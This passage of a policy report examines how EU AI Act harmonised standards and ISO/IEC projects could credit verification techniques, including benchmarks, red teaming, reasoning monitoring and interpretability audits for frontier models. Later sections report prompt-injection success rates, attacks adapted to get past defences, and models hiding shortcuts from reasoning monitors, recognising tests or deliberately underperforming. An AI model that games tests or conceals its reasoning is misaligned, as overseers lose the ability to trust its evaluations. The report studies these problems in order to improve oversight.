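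The regulator should treat products already in service separately, because grounding every aircraft verified with a faulty tool could do more harm than the fault, especially if other checks remain. It should set deadlines for new evidence according to the assurance level, and act at once only if the product may be unsafe.

Under these rules, companies could lose credit they have already paid for, which may make a new technique even less attractive to them. To limit that loss, the rules should state the grounds for withdrawal in advance and give developers time to produce other evidence. Developers should also not lose credit just for reporting a fault, or they will have a reason to keep quiet. Without any rules, companies would still face the risk of withdrawal but could not estimate it.

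## Write the technique into European harmonised standards

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act must disprove conformity, so they have less freedom than aviation regulators to question weak evidence. If the standard admits an immature technique, every provider in the EU can claim credit for it from the day of the citation.

The standards being prepared cover what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For aircraft, EASA's NPA 2025-07 would instead bring the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

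### What Article 40 lets the Commission cite

Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that meet all or part of a harmonised standard, and the European Commission can also limit a standard's citation. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

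Suppose clause 6 of a robustness standard describes tests, and clause 7 lets a provider replace them with a mathematical proof. If the proof tools turned out to be unreliable, the Commission could restrict the citation to exclude clause 7, and providers could still rely on clause 6.

A provider that does not follow the standard can show in another way that it meets the law, but must then describe its solutions in detail in its technical documentation. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has used a standard. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, Article 43 allows self-assessment only if the provider has fully applied the cited standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body, which is an independent assessor, must examine the system. If a biometric standard included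 a weak technique, the authorities would have to disprove the conformity of systems that relied on it, and an outside assessor might never have seen the evidence.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires the Commission to request standards that help a product comply with the AI Act and other EU product laws together. Under the Omnibus, some systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy certain conditions. Their providers may not need an AI Act standard on cybersecurity.

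### Common specifications under Article 41

Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that do not fit the request or neglect fundamental rights. It can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is also cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows harmonised standards.

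CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, but the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. In the meantime, it might issue guidance, which would not give a presumption of conformity.

Common specifications are a worse place for an immature technique than a harmonised standard is. A provider that departs from a harmonised standard has to show that it meets the law, but under Article 41 one that departs from common specifications has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent to them. If the specifications named a technique whose miss rate nobody had measured, a company using a different technique would have to argue that it was equivalent without knowing how well the named one works. The Commission should therefore limit any common specifications to objectives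 and well-established tests. It must repeal them, or the relevant parts, once it cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements.

### What the Commission asked the committee to write

The European Commission's current request is C(2025) 3871, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*. It replaced a 2023 request and gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August 2025, to finish.

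The request leaves room for judgement about verification, because the standards must include methods for verification, validation and testing, objectively verifiable criteria, and practical ways to assess compliance only "where applicable". The standards must also reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the European Commission defines as a stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. The Commission adds that this does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or insufficiently mature.

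The committee can cite this definition when it leaves out an immature technique, but the request doesn't forbid immature techniques or set a test for maturity. The committee could use the four gaps in miss rate, scope, procedure and assessors as its test.

For accuracy, the request requires providers to choose suitable metrics, measure them reliably and declare the results. It defines accuracy as the system's ability to do its task, which is broader than the percentage of right answers. For robustness, it only requires the committee to cover everything in Article 15(4), which deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under the request, the standards should also cover systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. The aviation committee made its first edition easier to write by excluding such systems, but the European committee must cover them somewhere in its set of standards.

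The European Commission reviews drafts against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It says the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The last rule is awkward for a technique whose results depend on the tester's skill, because the committee cannot easily specify who may do the testing. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

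### One standard cited and the rest in draft

The first standard for the Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, records its adoption on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the other standards were still under development.

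CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation, aimed mainly at Article 17 of the Act. That article requires a provider to have procedures for testing its systems and to decide how often to use them. A provider could have excellent procedures and still use a test that misses most faults. Quality management was a fairly safe place to start because the presumption of conformity covers how a provider organises its testing, not whether its system is accurate or robust.

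The table combines the Parliament's account with two lists from Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's quality website.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Drafts |
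| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229, part 2 in the older list | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |

Part 2 of prEN 18229 covers accuracy and robustness in the older Portail Qualité list, but transparency in the newer one. The committee seems to have split the first part into three, so accuracy and robustness have presumably moved to a later part.

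CEN and CENELEC share working drafts only with participating bodies until a public consultation called the Enquiry. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the request and the checklist to predict what the standards will require of a verification method. The drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity deserve the most attention because they are the most likely to name particular tests.

### The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties

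The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because standards were late. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Recital 2, late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
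|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws regulate, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even with the extra time, providers would have little time to use a new standard before the Annex III duties begin. CEN and CENELEC planned to open the Enquiry on EN 18286 in late 2025, and the Commission cited the standard about a year later. At that pace, a draft that enters its Enquiry in January 2027 will get its citation around the end of that year, just as the duties begin.

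The delay also means that people who apply for jobs through high-risk software must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. But without the delay, the Act's requirements would have applied in August 2026 with no cited standards. Many companies would probably have invented their own tests, and some would later have had to repeat the work.

### Faster drafting and the dispute over consensus

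CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the drafting. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the measures their technical boards adopted in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI, would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments.

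The boards also shortened the approval process. Normally, national standards bodies vote at the Enquiry and again in a Formal Vote on the revised text. Under the October decision, a draft that passes the Enquiry is published without a Formal Vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version.

CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm article, reports that several committee members warned the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Critics said a smaller group of drafters and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus". The drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which members were finding it hard to agree.

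CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that working groups still see each draft, and that the Enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups.

Putting off the comments is a bigger risk than using a small drafting group. A few experts can write a clearer text than a hundred, as long as others can still correct it. But if someone points out during the Enquiry that a recommended test misses a common fault, and the vote is still positive, the committee would publish the test anyway and fix it in the next version. If the Commission cited the first version, providers could rely on the faulty test until the fix was published and cited.

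The European Commission's review of standards offers some protection. After a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that standards go through a meaningful review of their substance before approval. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Its officials might notice that a test is vague or impossible to reproduce, but they are less likely to discover how many faults it misses, because that would require testing it in a trial.

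In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory also argued that large technology companies dominate the drafting. The Commission cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies, and outsiders cannot easily check because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent. The Ombudsman suggested that the Commission encourage more transparency.

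The committee can reasonably prioritise speed for clauses on records, documentation and familiar tests, where a mistake is fairly easy to see and correct, but it should not use the shortened process to admit a new verification technique. The DO-178C committee limited the credit for simulation because its full membership could reject the specialists' text before publication.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

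Harmonised standards can also cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any for these models as of October 2026. Yet Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets providers demonstrate compliance by relying on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Code gives no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can question a signatory's evidence without first having to disprove anything.

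The Code's chapter on safety and security calls for evaluations that suit the model and the risk, including some open-ended testing. The evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce the results, and must try to bring out abilities that people misusing the model could realistically reach. Independent outside evaluators must take part, with some exceptions. The Code lists examples of methods, such as question sets and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, but does not prescribe one for every risk. Its introduction says that alternative methods deserve recognition if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The Code therefore mostly sets objectives and lets the provider choose the technique.

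The Code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, beyond best practice, while the standardisation request for high-risk systems uses it to mean accepted good practice. The Code's meaning suits a field where a good evaluation can be out of date within months, but a harmonised standard written that way would soon give legal protection to an old method. If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models, it should use the more cautious definition from the high-risk request for cited clauses and leave newer methods to the Code.

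Broad duties do need explanation later. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted a commitment about who in a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The report compares the Code's wording with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns that wording into a checklist. A similar report could describe accepted ways to do model evaluations, and the Commission could correct it without amending a standard.

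### Put the objective and the technique in separate parts

The committee can apply the DO-178C approach to high-risk systems by publishing its standards in parts. One part would contain the objective and a well-established way of meeting it. Another would contain a newer technique, and the Commission could cite that part later, restrict it or withdraw it without affecting the first.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into "invite" and "reject". The objective is that irrelevant changes to an application, such as a new font or date format, should rarely change the decision. Part 1 lists the changes to try and sets a limit of 2%. The company takes 1,000 applications that it did not use in development, makes one randomly chosen change to each, and counts how many decisions change. It passes if no more than 12 do, because that result gives 95% confidence that the true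 rate is below 2% for similar applications and changes.

Part 2 describes a newer tool that searches for the changes most likely to alter a decision. The tool might find faults that random changes miss, but at first nobody knows how often it overlooks one. The Commission therefore cites only Part 1, so companies can use the tool but must also run the random test. If trials later show that the tool finds at least as many faults as the random test, the Commission can cite Part 2 and let companies drop the random test. If the tool proves unreliable after that, the Commission withdraws the Part 2 citation and companies go back to Part 1.

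Under the standardisation request, a clause that only points to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements addressed in that standard, so Part 1 must contain a complete method. Each part also needs its own Annex Z, which maps its clauses to the legal requirements. A standard in parts fits the European Commission's existing instructions to the committee, which are to separate the clauses necessary for compliance from the rest and to offer a range of technical solutions.

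European law does not formally give partial credit, because a clause either gives a presumption of conformity or does not. The committee can still reproduce the levels of credit by choosing where to put the text.

| Credit for the technique | Where the text goes | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting information | A technical report | Run the usual test; the technique is optional |
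| Addition to existing evidence | A cited part that requires both | Run the usual test and the new technique |
| Replacement for one objective | A cited part that covers only that objective | Choose either method |
| Replacement for several objectives | A cited part with a separate justification for each | Choose either method for each objective |

JTC 21 is already preparing a document of the kind in the first row. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a technical report that will explain how the standards fit together but will not give a presumption of conformity.

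For pilot projects, the committee could use regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The authority writes a report at the end and can publish it if the company agrees, which makes the process more open than most aviation issue papers. But member states have until 2 August 2027 to get their sandboxes running, four months before the Annex III duties begin, so few results will be available for the first standards. This is another reason to leave new techniques out of those standards.

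The committee will also have to set its own risk limits. Aviation has five assurance levels, but the AI Act puts a hiring tool and a safety component for a power grid in the same high-risk category. The committee could therefore limit Part 2 to certain systems, such as those with a few numerical inputs and an easy way to correct wrong decisions. The request allows standards for particular sectors and, in some cases, particular uses. The draft on computer vision shows that the committee is willing to write for one type of system.

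A harmonised standard must be based on a request from the Commission, and the current request expires on 28 February 2027. Unless the Commission extends it, it will probably have to issue a new request to cover any technique that matures later. It could include such techniques in the request for joint standards that the Digital Omnibus requires.

### An objective without a method gives little legal certainty

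Companies want harmonised standards mainly to know in advance what will satisfy the authorities. A clause that said only "the system shall be appropriately robust" would add nothing to Article 15. It would probably also fail the Commission's checklist, since two companies could test the same system differently and both claim to comply. If the Commission cited the clause anyway, an authority would struggle to disprove conformity because it would have no agreed measure.

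This is a good argument for putting a method in the cited part, but the method doesn't have to be new. The random test in the hiring example is simple, reproducible and easy to judge. It will miss some rare faults that a better tool might find, and Part 1 should say so. A small company can run the test without hiring specialists, while a company with a better technique can use both and help collect the evidence for Part 2.

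For some requirements, even a simple method will not be good enough. For example, there may be no known way to choose representative tests for a system that keeps learning from its users. The committee should then leave that requirement uncovered and say so in Annex Z, as the request already requires when a standard covers the law only partly. Providers would get no presumption of conformity on that point and would have to make their own case. This is less convenient for them, but authorities would remain free to question weak evidence while people look for a better test.

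A company could also complain that a technique it has paid for might lose its citation. The Commission can soften this by delaying the withdrawal, as it often does when a new edition replaces an old one. It should act faster when the technique has missed faults that could seriously harm people. Companies that can still run the Part 1 test could return to it after a withdrawal, so they would have to do some more testing but not rebuild their whole case for compliance.

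## Judge which frontier model evaluations are ready for ISO/IEC standards

The European Commission has not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, so ISO and IEC may publish the first formal standards on how to test them. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available, are the hardest to test. Developers use capability evaluations to test what these models can do, often to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

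Proof is rarely possible for models this large. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledged this in a 2025 outline of a testing standard, according to comments by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit whose members are AI companies. A committee therefore has to work with techniques that sample a model's behaviour or look for clues in its reasoning and internal workings.

### The ISO/IEC projects

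SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, has three relevant documents in its 42119 series on testing. It has also considered a separate standard on large language models, numbered 26200.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying general software testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered April 2025, still an approved work item in August 2026 |
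| TS 42119-8 | Quality of generative text systems, including benchmarking and red teaming | Approved work item in June 2026 |
| 26200 | Evaluation, ethical use and interoperability of large language models | Back at the preliminary stage since January 2026 |

Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adapts the existing 29119 software testing series to AI. Testers identify a system's risks and use them to choose the tests. Part 2 applies to all kinds of AI but, according to the ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8, gives no specific guidance on generative text systems.

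Part 7 deals with red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC intends it to cover the whole process, from choosing attacks to reporting the results, for any type of AI. It must reach its final vote by April 2028 under the 36-month limit on drafting. ISO/IEC assigned it to the joint group that is drafting Part 3, on formal methods and simulation.

Singapore proposed Part 8. In their 2026 press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG present it as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI and promise more reproducible and comparable results. However, ISO/IEC registered it as a technical specification.

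Part 8 would cover only prompt attacks on systems that take text and return text. It would therefore be a poor fit for testing whether a model can break into a computer network, because the model has to operate tools as well as write. The proposal also rules out quantitative details such as a minimum number of prompts. If one laboratory tried 50 prompts and another tried 5,000, and both reported that no attack succeeded, both might comply even though their results couldn't be sensibly compared.

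ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard on neural network robustness, has the same weakness. The committee could require testers to report how many prompts they used, how they chose them and how much time the attackers had, instead of setting one number for every product.

Part 8 is also supposed to build on Part 7, so a delay to one could hold up the other. The committee could reduce this risk by leaving red teaming to Part 7 and limiting Part 8 to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

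The vote on whether to start ISO/IEC project 26200, *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models*, closed on 9 December 2025. By 27 January 2026, the project was back at the preliminary stage, which suggests that the proposal failed or needed rewriting. The delay matters little for frontier models because the project's scope excludes proprietary models, including the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

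MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes benchmarks, is helping to write Part 8 and says Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 cite its benchmarks as examples. Its experience is useful, but MLCommons would benefit if the standard's description of a good benchmark matched its own products. The earlier check with two unrelated teams would help here, provided the teams used different benchmarks.

### Guidance from the evaluation institutes and NIST

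*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed agreed procedure, and it comes from outside ISO. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed it in July 2026. It is for external evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers.

The Network asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test. They should then read some of the questions and consider whether the model could have seen the answers during training. They should also check for saturation, where the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

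Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, settings or tools. Evaluators try different prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, because a prompt tuned on the final questions would inflate the result. The Network regards mixing the two sets as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

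These proportions work poorly for a small benchmark. With 200 questions, an evaluator might keep 50 for the final score, and a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The Network notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentages. A standard should therefore set a maximum margin of error and let evaluators work out how many questions they need.

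Comparing models fairly is also difficult. The Network wants the same scoring rules for every model, but it accepts that evaluators may need different prompts to find out what each one can do. A more skilled team can therefore get a higher score from the same model. The Network's partial remedy is to have evaluators record every setting they tried, including those they discarded.

The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves), studies of how much a model helps human users, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can learn from it how to produce a sound score but not what score would make a model safe to release. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will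 next work on other common problems, particularly with agents.

This boundary is useful to SC 42 because it shows where specialists from ten governments have agreed. Much of the guidance could become a technical specification with little change, but the committee would have to draw on other sources for most of its rules on red teaming and agents.

NIST has been preparing its own contribution through its Zero Draft project. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum welcomed the outline but asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. It also wanted NIST to distinguish a model from the finished system, which may have extra safeguards, and to distinguish testing during development from testing for conformity assessment. A means of compliance needs testing for conformity assessment because it is meant to satisfy someone other than the developer.

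The Forum recommended contributing the draft to SC 42. Its members would have to pass the resulting tests, so its advice is not neutral. But some of its requests, such as clear procedures for involving virologists and other specialists, would make testing harder for its members.

### How much credit each technique deserves

None of the four techniques in the table is ready to replace an existing check, so all four belong on the two lowest rungs of the ladder of credit.

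| Technique | Claim it can support | Main assumption | Credit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The model can do tasks like those in the test | The tasks resemble real use, and the scores are accurate | Addition to existing evidence |
| Red teaming | Someone can get round a safeguard in a particular way | Real attackers are no more capable than the testers | Addition for attacks found; supporting information if none are found |
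| Monitoring written reasoning | The model considered a particular bad action | The model writes down the reasoning that matters | Supporting information |
| Interpretability-based audits | Something inside the model is linked to a behaviour | The auditors have understood what they found | Supporting information |

### Benchmarks

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model performs in use. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on a single try. If the tries were independent, it would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

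A developer that wants to claim a model is reliable should report how consistently the model succeeds over repeated tries. For a claim about dangerous abilities, whether the model succeeds at least once may matter more, because a criminal can keep trying.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set of questions, because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests. A committee that had built a standard around one of those older tests would have had to replace the test.

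Grading is another source of error. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for how robots behave around people, uses a language model as the grader. The model's grades agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled items, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

An automated judge that gets a tenth of all answers wrong may be good enough for comparing two average models, but not for measuring a rare ability. Suppose a model succeeds at 50 of 1,000 dangerous tasks. The judge will accept about 45 of the real successes and 95 of the failures, so the model's score will be 14% instead of 5%. People should check every reported success in such a test, along with a sample of the reported failures.

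Human ratings can validate an automatic grader only if the human raters agree with each other. For the *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts reviewed sample conversations between simulated users and AI models. On four measures that several experts rated, pairs of experts gave the same rating between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. Reviewers also wanted to change the measure's label in 30.3% of their assessments. An automatic grader cannot be accurate on such a measure until people agree on what it means.

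The *LUDIUS* team also tested whether its benchmark measured what it was supposed to. In one part, the robot has to follow social norms set by the testers. When the team reversed the norms and reran the test, 56 of the 57 cases that had passed before still passed. This is good evidence that the models followed the norms they were given rather than simply relying on their training. A committee could ask for a similar check whenever a model might pass for the wrong reason.

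Benchmark results should count as supplementary evidence of compliance because much of the procedure is agreed and many of the errors can be measured. They should count only for tasks similar to those tested.

### Red teaming

A successful attack is strong evidence because others can usually repeat it, much as they can check a counterexample from a proof tool. An unsuccessful campaign is much harder to interpret, because the testers may not have been good enough.

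Attack success rates can also mislead. 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Google's launch data for Gemini 4 Argon, reports test results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a persistent attacker may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

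Real attackers also adapt their methods to the defence they face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same against 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, so their tests were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

There are signs of agreement on procedure. *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security organisation OWASP, sets out eight phases, from planning to fixing the faults, and calls for reproducible findings. It could help supply the procedure that Part 7 lacks, but the miss rate would still be unknown. To estimate that rate, a committee could have developers plant weaknesses in a test system and count how many each red team finds.

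For now, red teaming should count towards meeting an objective that requires the developer to look for ways round its safeguards and fix what it finds. The developer should report how much time and access the testers had, and whether they could change their attacks after seeing the defences. A claim that nobody can get round the safeguards should receive no credit.

### Monitoring written reasoning

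Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another model can check this reasoning for plans to cheat or deceive. This can reveal an intention that isn't apparent from the final answer, but only if the model writes it down.

Google found that training can easily weaken checks that rely on a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common.

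Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. A perfect reader of its reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end. Detected shortcuts would have fallen by about a tenth, which would look like an improvement, while the model's behaviour got worse and the number of shortcuts its reasoning didn't reveal roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which makes the penalty the likely cause. But this was a small training run that Google did not use for any released model, so the figures do not show how often released models take shortcuts without mentioning them.

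Models may also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this better than any other current model, but nobody knew when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. A committee therefore can't assume that a monitoring result for one model applies to another.

Google could measure the silent shortcuts only because it had another way to detect them. A standard should require developers to measure them in each model, using tasks that contain a known shortcut, and to disclose any training that could have put pressure on the written reasoning. With that information, the standard could accept monitoring as a supplement to other evidence. Monitoring is already worth doing because finding an explicit plan to deceive is a good reason to investigate.

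### Interpretability-based audits

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing. In principle, this could reveal a tendency that the model does not show in tests or in its written reasoning.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send it prompts. A committee needs this kind of trial because the researchers inserted the fault and knew the right answer.

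The trial does not show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data and used other methods. Four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a miss rate. A goal that researchers train into a model may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

An audit can therefore give leads that other tests may confirm, but an audit that finds nothing should not count in the model's favor. ISO and IEC could publish a technical report on such trials and encourage researchers to repeat them with different models and auditors. The repeat trials should include some models with no planted goal, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

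### Objections to the comparison with aviation

A critic could reasonably say that lessons from aircraft software do not apply to frontier models, because aviation's methods depend on knowing what the software should do. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are fairly well understood. Nobody can list everything a frontier model should and should not do, so DO-333's check that the requirements are complete cannot be applied to one.

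Evaluations can still support narrow claims. Specialists can describe a way that someone might cause harm, identify the steps where a model could help, and test the model on those steps. Aviation engineers similarly work back from possible failures to the parts that could cause them. The developer should get credit for the steps tested and should state which other routes to harm nobody has examined.

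Models also change much faster than aircraft. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on a general index of ability. Google's previous model larger than its Flash class, released just over seven months earlier, scored 30. At that pace, Google would release about five such models in the 36 months that ISO allows for drafting a standard. Years of experience with one model, the kind of evidence that might justify a higher risk level in aviation, will rarely be available.

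A standard should therefore credit the evaluation procedure and require new results for each model. This resembles tool qualification, where a tool's credit applies only within one project. A committee can still build experience with the procedure by recording how often people later discover an ability that the tests missed.

A more serious objection is that a model, unlike the elevator function, may recognise a test and behave differently. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A language model can behave this way without anyone programming it to. The Network warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, and that measuring this awareness is still an open research problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026)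 has a section on awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

This undermines the assumption, in both benchmarks and red teaming, that behaviour in tests is a fair sample of behaviour in use. Researchers can use inserted faults here too, by training a copy of a model to hide an ability during tests and seeing whether evaluators notice. Evaluators should also keep a check that does not depend on the test, such as comparing the results with records of real use after release. Until such checks work well, a model's failure to do something in a test should count for much less than its success.

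Independent experts are scarcer in frontier AI evaluation than in aviation, where accredited evaluators assess routine evidence. Judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes specialists in both AI and biology. Publishing the test in detail could also help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, argues for as much openness as possible while withholding dangerous details and material that could leak into training data.

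Pilot projects are still worthwhile, but they can't all publish as much as Airbus did. The developer could publish the claim, the procedure and the pass mark, and show the dangerous questions only to vetted evaluators. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first work out which decision the results will inform and start with light tests. The same approach would also help a committee choose its first pilots.

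The last objection is that ISO and IEC lack a regulator's authority. They can describe good evidence, but they cannot grant credit, inspect a developer's records or withdraw approval. In aviation, a regulator must approve an airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it. No regulator has an equally established and comprehensive system for frontier models, although the European Commission can question the evidence of companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice.

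The aviation steps that depend on a regulator's decision therefore have to wait, or apply only where a law gives someone the power to make that decision. A committee can still set conditions for evidence, require full reporting and review the standard regularly. Customers and insurers could use the standard in their contracts, though they can't normally make a developer hand over unfavourable results.

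### Standards that develop alongside the technology

In *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*, Galvez (2026) reports two officials' arguments for setting standards early. Choy Sauw Kook of Enterprise Singapore told the SC 42 meeting in April that standards "must evolve alongside emerging technologies" and could no longer wait for markets to mature. Ng Cher Pong, who heads the government's digital media regulator, warned against a "glacial pace". They argued that common tests would make results easier to compare and let companies innovate with more confidence.

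Waiting for ISO won't stop companies from selling certificates either. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British standards organisation launched schemes in October that cover the performance of large language models. Customers may start to rely on such certificates before ISO members agree on the tests.

Setting a standard early can keep a weak method in use, because companies train staff and buy software to meet the standard and then have a reason to resist changes. AI developers may also train models to do well on the named test without making them safer. The Network warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. A standard could strengthen that tendency by rewarding the tests that are cheapest to run.

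Both sides are partly right, because some parts of a test go out of date much faster than others. A list of benchmark questions may be useless within two years, while the rule against tuning prompts on the final questions will probably still be sound in ten.

SC 42 should therefore standardise the slower-changing parts now. For benchmarks, these include defining the claim in advance, keeping the question sets separate, checking the grader against people and reporting the margin of error. The committee should keep particular benchmarks and pass marks out of the main text. It could list examples in a technical report and review them every year, without implying that a good score makes a model safe.

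The committee should first set requirements for how red teaming is reported, then add requirements on method once different teams can find most of the same planted weaknesses. Monitoring models' written reasoning and interpretability-based audits belong in technical reports for now. The evaluation institutes are well placed to run the trials, and SC 42 could invite them to publish what their methods miss as well as what they find.

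## Worked example of a test said to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer has given its model 299 chances to break into a simulated company network, and the model has failed every time. The developer asks a standards committee to accept such results as evidence that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. It also wants to drop a more expensive study, in which security specialists attack a network with the model's help. This developer, its results and the committee's pass marks are invented, but the results from named organisations are real.

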